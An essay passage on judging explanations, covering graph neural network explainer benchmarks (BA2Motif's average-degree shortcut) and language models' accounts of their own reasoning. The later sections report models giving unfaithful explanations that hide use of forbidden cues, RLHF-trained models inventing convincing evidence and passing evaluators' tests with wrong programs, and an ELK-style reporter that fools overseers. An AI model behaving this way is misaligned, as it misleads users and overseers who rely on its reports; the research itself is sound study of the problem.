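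A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A graph neural network classifies graphs by passing messages along the edges. Each node starts with a list of numbers, such as a code for the type of atom, and at every step the network updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. After three steps, a node's list reflects everything within three edges of it. The network then pools the lists, often by adding them up, and predicts a label such as "toxic". Explainers for these networks usually score the importance of each node or edge. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for such explainers, notes that collecting correct explanations is even harder for graphs than for other data because graphs are abstract.

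### How designers plant an answer

BA2Motif is a standard test set of 1,000 graphs that needs no annotators. Each graph has a random background, grown one node at a time so that new nodes tend to join those that already have many edges. The designers attach one of two five-node shapes to this background, either a ring or a "house", which is the same ring with one extra edge across it, making a square with a triangular roof. The shape determines the graph's label, and its five nodes serve as the correct explanation.

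Researchers still use planted answers in serious work. For example, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) used planted shapes to test four explainers that they also applied to gene activity in breast cancer.

The labels in BA2Motif come from a known rule, but an explainer is supposed to reveal the rule the network learned. The two rules can differ whenever something else about the graphs predicts the label equally well. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting a true explanation to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about", which nobody can do.

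### The average-degree rule

In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda trained three types of graph network on four datasets with planted shapes. Two types, GIN and GC, learn separate weights for each step of message passing. The third, GESN, repeats one step with random, untrained weights and learns only how to read the result. The best network of each type got every graph right on all four datasets, including graphs held back for testing.

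Class activation mapping (CAM), one of the explainers, splits the network's output score into one contribution per node. On BA2Motif, its AUROC against the planted shape was 0.911 for GIN, 0.843 for GC and 0.769 for GESN. Fontanesi and colleagues looked for another rule that GESN might have learned, rather than counting its lower score against the explainer, as is normal in a benchmark. They found one in the graphs' average degree.

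A node's degree is the number of edges that meet at it. Every edge has two ends, so a graph with *N* nodes and *E* edges has an average degree of 2*E*/*N*. In BA2Motif the background has 20 nodes and 19 edges, and one more edge attaches the shape. The ring adds five nodes and five edges, and the house adds five nodes and six edges:

$$
\text{ring: } \frac{2(19+1+5)}{25} = 2.00 \qquad\qquad \text{house: } \frac{2(19+1+6)}{25} = 2.08
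$$

Fontanesi and colleagues measured exactly these values, with no variation within either class. The dataset's published average also fits. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) reports an average of 25.48 edges per graph, almost halfway between 25 and 26, for a set with 500 graphs in each class.

A network can therefore classify every graph correctly by checking whether the average degree is above, say, 2.04, without detecting a house. This rule is easy to learn. All nodes in BA2Motif start with the same number. If that number is 1, adding up the values of a node's neighbours gives the node's degree in one step, and pooling the degrees gives their total for the graph.

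The rule also works on two of the other datasets. In BA2grid, where one class has a three-by-three grid attached and the other has no shape, the average degree is 2.20 to 2.40 with the grid and 1.87 to 1.93 without. In GridHouse, the average degree is 2.34 to 2.50 for graphs with both a grid and a house, and 2.06 to 2.30 for graphs with only one of the two. The rule fails on the fourth dataset, HouseColors, where the label depends on the colour of the house and both classes range from 2.03 to 2.35. On HouseColors, CAM and integrated gradients matched the planted shape well for all three networks, with AUROCs of 0.947 to 0.996.

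Whether the average-degree rule is a shortcut depends on what the network is for. It is as accurate as the planted rule on every graph in these three datasets. But a 100-node graph with a house attached to a larger background would have an average degree of only 2.02, so a network with a threshold of 2.04 would classify it as a ring.

### Which rule each network learned

To score explanations against the second rule, Fontanesi and colleagues made a second reference from the nodes with a degree above 3, because these raise the average. Hardly any of them belong to the planted shape. A corner of the house has two or three edges, and only the corner attached to the background can reach four. These are the AUROCs for BA2Motif under both references:

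| Network and explainer | Planted shape | High-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GESN, CAM | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| GESN, integrated gradients | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| GIN, CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GIN, integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| GC, CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| GC, integrated gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |

GESN's CAM score also rose to 1.0 on BA2grid and GridHouse. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the average-degree rule, while GIN and GC learned the planted one. If they are right about GESN, its heat maps are accurate, even though they look wrong to anyone expecting a house because they highlight well-connected nodes in the background.

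The evidence for GIN and GC is weaker. GC's scores on BA2Motif rose under the second rule with both explainers. GIN's results on BA2grid depend on the explainer. Its integrated-gradients score rose from 0.863 to 1.0, which suggests the degree rule, but its CAM score fell from 0.954 to 0.822, which suggests the grid. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute the rise to the explainer, since gradients tend to favour high-degree nodes when the nodes' own features carry no information. This is reasonable, but it also makes the integrated-gradients scores weak evidence about GESN.

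The method is somewhat circular because it uses explainers to find out which rule a network learned, then uses that rule to judge the explainers. Fontanesi and colleagues dropped a fourth explainer, GNNExplainer, as unreliable because its scores against the planted shapes were usually close to those of random guesses. But it was already in doubt whether the planted shapes were the right reference, and they don't report how GNNExplainer scored under the second rule.

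It is also not obvious which nodes a correct explanation of the average-degree rule should mark. Every edge contributes equally to the average, so "nodes with a degree above 3" is one choice among several.

An experimenter could test without an explainer whether GESN and GIN learned different rules. The degree and shape rules give the same answer on every graph in BA2Motif, so the test needs new graphs on which they differ. Adding one edge to the background of a ring graph gives it 26 edges and an average degree of 2.08. A network that uses average degree should then classify it as a house, while one that uses shape should still classify it as a ring. Deleting a background edge from a house graph does the reverse. Both edits are needed because the added edge creates a loop in the background, which no training graph had, and that unfamiliarity alone might change a network's answer. If GESN's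 answer changed with the number of edges in both tests and GIN's did not, the claim that they learned different rules would be well supported.

*GNNInterpreter* (2022) reports an experiment of this kind on another planted dataset. The network was 99.64 percent accurate at recognising the planted shapes. An explainer generated graphs that the network strongly associated with each class, and these differed somewhat from the real shapes. The researchers guessed from the differences what looser rule the network was using, drew other shapes that fit it, and tested them. For a shape called House-X, they found eight shapes that the network was very likely to label House-X, although all belonged in the class "others". The network had learned a feature of House-X rather than the whole shape, which its near-perfect accuracy had not revealed.

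### When comparison with the planted answer misleads

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, had already warned about planted answers. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, summarise the problems they identified:

- **Redundant evidence:** more than one part of the graph can justify the label. If a graph contains two houses, a network needs only one of them, and an explainer that correctly marks that one will miss half the reference.
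- **Weak networks:** a network that often gets the label wrong has probably not learned the designer's rule, so there is no reason to expect a faithful explanation to show it.
- **Trivial answers:** some references are so easy to find that picking random nodes or edges does well, much as a dot in the centre of a photograph does in the pointing game.

Requiring high accuracy deals with weak networks but not with redundant evidence, since all of Fontanesi and colleagues' networks were perfectly accurate. In response, Faber and colleagues designed their own synthetic tests. The published code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes three, named infection, community and saturation. The saturation test concerns negative evidence, meaning evidence against a label. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), by Himmelhuber and colleagues, also identifies common pitfalls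 in how researchers generate synthetic data, in their evaluation metrics and in how they present explanations.

The planted shape can also be larger than what the network needs. In BA2Motif, the house contains a triangle, and neither the ring nor the background does, so a network can recognise a house by its roof. If it does, an explainer that correctly marks just the three roof nodes has an IoU of 0.60 with the five-node reference, while one that marks the whole house scores 1.00 despite including two nodes the network did not use.

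AUROC can make a poor match with the planted shape look better than it is. Suppose an explainer for a BA2Motif graph ranks five background nodes highest, then the five nodes of the shape, then everything else. None of its top five nodes belongs to the shape, but each node of the shape outranks 15 of the 20 background nodes, so the AUROC is 0.75. GESN's AUROC of 0.769 against the planted shape could therefore come from a map that ranks the busiest background nodes first.

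Some designers have changed the shapes to avoid overlap. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) uses a dataset called BA-HouseGrid, with a house in one class and a three-by-three grid in the other, because a house and a grid don't share structure the way a house and a ring do. But the house and grid still have different numbers of edges. On a 20-node background like BA2Motif's, the average degree would be 2.08 with the house and 2.21 with the grid.

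### Deleting the planted edges and retraining

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, tested whether planted edges matter by removing them. Simple deletion has the same drawback here as blanking out pixels in a photograph, since the damaged graphs are unfamiliar to the network. On BA2Motif, one such test rated random explanations above the planted ones. Amara and colleagues therefore retrained the network after each round of deletions, as follows:

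1. Rank the edges of every graph from most to least important.
2. Delete the top 10 percent from both the training and the test graphs.
3. Continue training the network on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat with 20 percent, 30 percent and so on.

If accuracy falls even after retraining, the deleted edges contained information that the remaining edges could not replace.

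They compared three orders for removing edges on BA-HouseGrid. With retraining, accuracy fell sharply after 10 percent of edges were removed if the planted edges went first, began to fall after 20 percent if the order was random, and didn't fall at all if the planted edges went last. Without retraining, all three orders lowered accuracy, even the one that removed only background edges at first, which confirms that the simple test was partly measuring unfamiliarity.

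Amara and colleagues found the same contrast between planted-first and planted-last on all five datasets that came with a reference. Three of these datasets contain molecules or handwritten digits, and their references come from knowledge of the subject instead of being planted. They conclude that the reference edges contain information crucial for correct predictions. However, on every dataset except Benzene, deleting edges at random did about as much damage as deleting the reference edges. They suggest that random deletion also removes some reference edges, and that losing a few is enough to cause this damage.

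The test shows that the planted edges carry information about the label, but not that the original network used them as a shape. In BA2Motif, deleting the five edges of the ring or the six edges of the house leaves 20 edges in either case. This removes both the shape and the difference in average degree, so a network that relied on either would fail. Deleting ten background edges from each graph instead leaves 15 edges in graphs with a ring and 16 in graphs with a house, so a network could still classify them by shape or by average degree. A network that had never detected a house could therefore produce the same results as one that had. Retraining may also cause the network to learn a different rule from the damaged graphs than the one it used before.

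The test gives a different ranking of explainers from the usual comparisons. Gradient-based methods had done better than GNNExplainer in those comparisons, but in this test the edges they ranked highest were mostly less informative than randomly chosen ones.

### What newer benchmarks check

Most newer benchmarks improve the reference without testing whether the network uses it. Agarwal and colleagues built a generator, ShapeGGen, to avoid the problems that Faber and colleagues had described. They score each explanation against whichever valid reference it matches best. This helps when the designers know all the valid references, but before 2024 nobody would have listed average degree as one for BA2Motif. The scoring can also reward a wrong explanation. If either of two chemical groups would justify a label and the network used the first, an explainer that highlights the second still gets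 a full score.

Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks via Weisfeiler–Leman*, take their references from real molecules. A program gives each atom a colour according to its element, then repeatedly recolours it according to its neighbours' colours, so atoms with the same colour have similar surroundings. It looks for a colour that is much more common in one class and discards the molecules that break the pattern. The colour then predicts the label perfectly in the remaining molecules, and the atoms around it become the reference. The resulting collection, OpenGraphXAI, contains 15 datasets.

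These references do not depend on what a chemist would expect, and some may not correspond to any meaningful chemical group. The method also guarantees that a standard graph network can learn the pattern. But it does not show that a given network did learn it, and other patterns may separate the same molecules. The researchers relied on high accuracy as evidence that the network had learned the pattern, although their own earlier work had shown that this was insufficient. CAM agreed best with the references on 13 of the 15 datasets. On one dataset it had an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.018 for a simple gradient method, which ranked the reference atoms below almost all the others. Only a test on the network itself could show whether the gradient method was wrong or the network depended on other atoms.

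Other recent work still assumes that the planted answer is the correct explanation. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) describes its version of BA2Motif as having a strictly defined rationale, yet gives the network each node's degree as input, which makes an average-degree rule even easier to learn. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates explainers that change edges until the label flips. It scores them partly by the share of changed edges that touch the planted shape, on the grounds that such explanations are intuitive for humans. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same score. If a network follows average degree, adding an edge far from the ring could flip the label and be an accurate explanation, but it would score zero.

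*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) instead uses an explanation to train new models and measures how well they perform on shifted data. This tests whether the explanation points to useful evidence, not whether an existing model used that evidence.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, come closest to a proper check. They studied networks in which one part selects some nodes as the explanation and another predicts the label from those nodes. In one dataset, the label depends on whether a graph has more red or more blue nodes, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The first part can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node for one label and the violet node for the other. The prediction is correct, but the explanation leaves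 out the red and blue nodes that determine the label. The selected node acts as a code for the label, the same kind of code that Jacovi and Goldberg looked for in highlighted text. This happened in ordinary training, where one network was 98.9 percent accurate while highlighting green and violet nodes. Azzolin and colleagues also showed that a network's explanations can be very close to the human reference yet leave out features the network relies on.

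Their test, called EST, keeps the explanation fixed, deletes various parts of the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if any deletion changes the prediction. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, it rejected 2.4 percent of one network's explanations and 99.5 percent of another's. The first network's explanations mostly marked the digit (AUROC 0.825 against the human reference), while the second's tended to mark the background (0.432). Comparing the explanations with the human reference would therefore have correctly identified the problem here. But EST can reject a faithful explanation because the reduced graphs look unfamiliar to the network, and it can't detect explanations that include too much. On a sentiment dataset, one network passed by marking the entire graph.

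Designers could test a planted shape the same way before using it as a reference. They would keep the house intact, vary the background, and check that the network still predicts "house". Then they would alter the house while keeping the number of edges constant, and check that the prediction changes. They could also remove rival rules from the data in advance. In BA2Motif, attaching each ring to the background with a second edge would give both classes 26 edges and the same average degree. If the network passes these tests, and no smaller part of the house would have been enough for the prediction, the planted shape is a sound reference for that network, though a different network trained on the same graphs would need its own tests.

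## A model's account of its own reasoning

People can ask a language model how it reached an answer, and it will reply in ordinary prose. This seems the most convenient kind of explanation, because it needs no heat map or annotators. But the model writes the reply like any other text, by predicting what should come next, and nothing in that process makes the reply match the computation behind the answer. To check the reply, researchers need an independent view of the computation, and they have a partial one for the simple task of adding two numbers.

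### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a second network that approximates it but is easier to read. This network has about 30 million parts, called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the features affect one another and the answer. The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, so they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself and measuring the effect on its output.

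For the prompt "36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other path determines the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

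No step carries a one, and none is needed, because the estimate already includes the sum of the 6 and the 9. The estimate can be quite rough, since any value between 90 and 100 leads to 95. The division into two paths is a simplification, because Claude also has features of intermediate precision.

The interventions mostly support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened throughout, but the estimate stayed mostly intact. Claude answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for rough size had the opposite effect. When they suppressed the feature for "6 + 9", the answers spread over about five numbers, as expected if the estimate remains and the last digit is lost.

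Suppressing the 9 produced 91, although the same logic predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a one. The better evidence against the school method is that each path still worked when the other was suppressed, whereas the school method requires adding the ones before finishing the tens column.

The "6 + 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when Claude predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if their account is correct.

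The researchers also asked Claude for the sum in an ordinary conversation, then asked how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how Claude had produced the sum in this conversation too, and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, but nobody showed it a method for doing addition. Its ability to add came from automatic adjustments to its weights during training, which favoured whatever produced correct answers.

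The reply is partly right. Claude does rely on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do, and it does work out that the sum of 6 and 9 ends in 5. The reply fails as a description of what the model did, but it is a good justification, because anyone can follow it to confirm that the answer is 95. For a user who only wants to check the sum, it is more helpful than an accurate description would be.

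### How a grader would score the two accounts

Suppose a grader expects the school method and gives one point each for adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 9. Claude's reply scores three out of three. A true account would be that the model estimated a sum near 92, looked up the last digit, 5, and combined the two. That account would score zero, or perhaps one point from a generous grader. A developer who used these grades to choose between versions of Claude would pick the version that describes its reasoning wrongly.

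The choice would matter to anyone trying to anticipate the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry will answer 85, ten too low, and will make this mistake only in sums that need a carry. If Claude works as the graph suggests, an estimate off by more than five would make its answer ten too high or ten too low, even in a sum with nothing to carry. This prediction follows from the two-path account, and Lindsey and colleagues did not measure it. An overseer who believed Claude's reply would have no reason to test for it.

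The graphs are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. So Claude could still have a carrying step that the method missed, but the interventions make it unlikely that Claude relies mainly on such a step.

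### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied three open models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent.

They found that a model's activation for a number *a*, the list of numbers that represents its internal state at that point, is close to

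$$
h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}
$$

where the periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and *C* is a matrix fitted to the data. The first entry grows steadily with the number, like a position on a ruler. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle that it goes round once every *T* steps, like the hand of a clock. A line and a circle together make a helix.

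A model can add on such a circle by adding angles. With a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. With a period of 100, each unit is only 3.6 degrees. The two numbers sit at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are so close on this circle that a little noise blurs the result, and the circles with shorter periods help determine the exact digit. This fits well with the rough and exact paths in Claude.

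To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum, then on a second sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activation for that number with the one from the first run. This raised the score of the first sum's answer by 8.34 on average at the best layer. Inserting only the helix formula's approximation of that activation raised the score by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

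Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, in which the model combines two helices into a third. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. They cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

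Anyone who can read a clock can follow this method, but hardly anyone would use it to explain 36 + 59. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits work in a similar way, since the units digit repeats every ten steps. An account can therefore be easy to understand and still score zero when it is judged by how well it matches the method taught in school.

### Rewarding explanations that people approve of

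Imitation alone can explain Claude's reply about carrying, but preference training adds another pressure. Developers build a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people would prefer, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model scores only the text, so it can't detect whether an explanation is true of the model that wrote it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that real and fabricated reasoning can earn the same reward under these conditions, and that training then favours whichever is easier to produce or more reliable.

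Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They are the same researchers who found that training on human highlights had changed only the top layer of a sentiment classifier. They gave the model a useful cue, told it not to use the cue, and checked whether its step-by-step explanation admitted using it. There were two tasks:

- In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" that contains the solution to that very problem, with an instruction not to use the solutions.
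- In BiasQA, the model chooses "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about, say, a toolmaker. The prompt tells it not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

To test whether the cue affected the answer, the researchers ran each prompt again without it, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the cue and the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present.

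The model used the cues even before preference training. On Math Book, including the solution in the prompt raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points but changed the share of explanations that mentioned using it by only 1.6 points. Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on the preferences of two reward models. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations for the model's default response and for the majority answer among 16 sampled responses.

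| | Math Book, default | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, default | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| After, smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| After, larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |

Unfaithful explanations became more common in six of the eight comparisons, though in one of the six the change was under a point. On BiasQA, the larger reward model made them clearly more common, while the smaller one made them slightly less common. So approval training can make explanations less faithful, but how much depends on what the reward model scores highly.

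Merely sampling 16 responses to each prompt and keeping the one that the larger reward model scored highest had a similar effect. Stereotyped answers on BiasQA rose from 56.7 to 72.4 percent, and the profession's contribution to them rose from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent. On Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. Greater use of the solution in the prompt can't explain the higher accuracy, because the advantage from having it there shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points.

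In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard form of preference training. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Each group judged responses that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which were which.

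For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public website. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write a couple of simple tests.

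| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, but the trained models had become better at sounding right. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, whereas the later arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One reader cited an argument's fabricated statistics as a reason to agree with its wrong answer. The trained models' programs were more tangled, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test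 its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem.

The students were no less careful with programs from the trained model. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests that the approval-like reward was the cause.

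These arguments defend an answer rather than describe how the model reached it, so the study measures persuasion, not faithfulness. It also used small models and strict time limits. But it bears directly on grading explanations by whether people find them convincing. If developers train on that grade, it no longer indicates that the answer is correct, which is the only use Jin and colleagues accepted for it.

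### Predicting a model from its explanations

A person who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into a test they call counterfactual simulatability:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to settle.
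3. People read the explanation and infer how the model would answer each related question. They discard questions that the explanation doesn't settle.
4. The model answers the related questions.
5. The explanation's precision is the share of these answers that match what people inferred.

For example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also answer yes if asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. But when Chen and colleagues asked, it answered no, so the explanation was a poor guide to the model even though it was sensible.

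On a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers made models explain the answer they had *not* chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent.

Other people rated how plausible each explanation was, judging its facts and its logic. For each question, the researchers compared four explanations, with each of two models giving one before its answer and one after. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012. Raters agreed only moderately on plausibility, with a correlation of 0.388. That noise would weaken any link, but it is hard to explain a correlation so close to zero by noise alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations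 people like may not help anyone predict what the models will do.

Their test is clearly better than asking whether an explanation looks right, because the model's own behaviour can refute the explanation. But the test can miss a false explanation, as Claude's addition shows. A reader who believes that Claude carries the one will predict that it answers 83 to 47 + 36, and Claude will very probably do so. The false account would get nearly perfect precision, because the school method and the two paths Claude actually uses almost always give the same answer. Simulatability can expose a false explanation only on questions where the explanation and the real process lead to different answers, and someone has to think of those questions.

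### Translating what a model knows, or simulating a person

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a general problem behind these results. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The picture would then look fine, even though the model may represent the tampering internally because that helps it predict the picture.

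An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions about what is really happening. People supply the correct answers for training, using cases they can understand. Two quite different reporters would do well:

- A **direct translator** finds what the model represents about the question and puts it into words.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage, and answers that.

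Suppose the cameras are pointed at a diamond. The training data contain quiet nights and clumsy thefts, which people label from the footage. Later, a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the cameras.

| Case | What happened | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night (training) | Diamond still there | Safe | Safe | Safe |
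| Clumsy theft (training) | Diamond gone | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Photograph (later) | Diamond gone | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so the training data can't favour either. They differ only when people need the reporter. If the photograph were added to the training data and the people labelling it were also fooled, training would penalise the translator for answering correctly.

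The problem is worse for questions about a model's own reasoning. People can correctly label a quiet night, but they generally can't label how a model added 36 and 59, even though the sum is trivial. If they write down the school method, every label is wrong, and training rewards the simulator from the first example. Any system that translates activations into English has the same problem if people judge its translations by what they expected to read.

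It is an open question whether training produces a reporter that translates what the model knows or one that simulates a person, but there is a respectable argument for optimism. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) review evidence in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can correct some of its teacher's mistakes. If a model already represents whether the diamond is there, reporting that fact may be simpler than simulating a person watching a video. But Harris and colleagues expect this to fail for systematic errors. If labellers are always fooled in the same way, the error is a simple pattern that the model can learn. The argument is also weakest when a model's reasoning is unlike ours, because that makes the reasoning harder to translate without making a person harder to simulate.

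Researchers have proposed training penalties that would make the human simulator score worse. A simulator's answers depend only on what a person could see, so one proposal is to penalize reporters whose answers change little with the model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. Suppose the footage leaves a person 80 percent sure that the diamond is safe. A reporter could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers, and answer "safe" 80 percent of the time and "stolen" otherwise. Its answers would vary with the internal state, as the penalty requires, without conveying anything the model represents about the diamond.

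### Attempts to test and train accurate accounts

Models' accounts of themselves do contain some information. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) repeated the prediction test on the same kind of yes-or-no questions. They compared predictions with and without the explanation, while Chen and colleagues had measured only predictions with it. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Two language models acted as judges, and people judged a smaller set of 50 questions with seven follow-ups each.

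Explanations helped both the people and the judges. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15, partly because the stronger judge already predicted well without them. The gain depended on how the researchers had altered the question. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than those written before it. So a model's account can be worth reading even if, as Chen and colleagues found, about a fifth of what readers infer from it is wrong. The study doesn't show that the accounts describe the models' computations, and Hong and Roth don't claim that it does.

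Training has had less success. Ferreira and colleagues tried to fix approval training by giving the reward model the information it lacks. During training, they ran each prompt with and without the cue. If removing the cue changed a correct or stereotyped answer, they added an admission to the response that it had used the cue. The reward model scored the response with this admission included, so a response could no longer earn a high reward by omitting it.

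On BiasQA, with the larger reward model, this cut unfaithful explanations from 20.8 to 12.3 percent, slightly below the 13.7 percent before any preference training. On Math Book, it cut them only from 27.2 to 23.6 percent. A simpler version, which added the confession whenever the answer changed, worked about as well on BiasQA but hardly at all on Math Book. Some of the improvement came from models using the cue less, rather than being more open about it. The method also works only if developers already know which cue to remove, so they could not have used it on Claude's addition before the graphs revealed the two paths.

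*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a more discouraging result from rewarding a model directly for faithfulness, measured by how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer. The reward did not measurably improve faithfulness over rewarding accuracy alone, or over no further training. It did not even increase the dependence it targeted. The researchers suggest that a model can earn the reward by depending on the presence of text in the trace, whatever that text says. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would distinguish this from dependence on the content, but the reward did not include that control. Results also varied more across three random starts of the accuracy training than between the different rewards, so a single successful run of such a method would be weak evidence that it works.

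Harris and colleagues tried to make a model answer truthfully even though its training rewarded it for agreeing with people. Each prompt gave a one-digit sum and a user's answer, and the model had to judge whether the answer was right. It earned one point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one. The prompt also described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers gave the model a description it had never encountered, of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

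With these descriptions, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent after the same training without them. With shuffled descriptions it accepted 47.6 percent, so the improvement came from their content. But only six of nine training runs improved, and in the other three the model accepted wrong answers as readily as before. The experiment concerns facts about sums, which the researchers could check, not the model's account of how it judged them. To train the model to describe that process accurately in the same way, they would need at least some examples in which the reward depended on what the model had actually done. Getting one such example for Claude's addition took a 30-million-feature replacement network and a series of interventions.

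## Reasoning steps graded by readers

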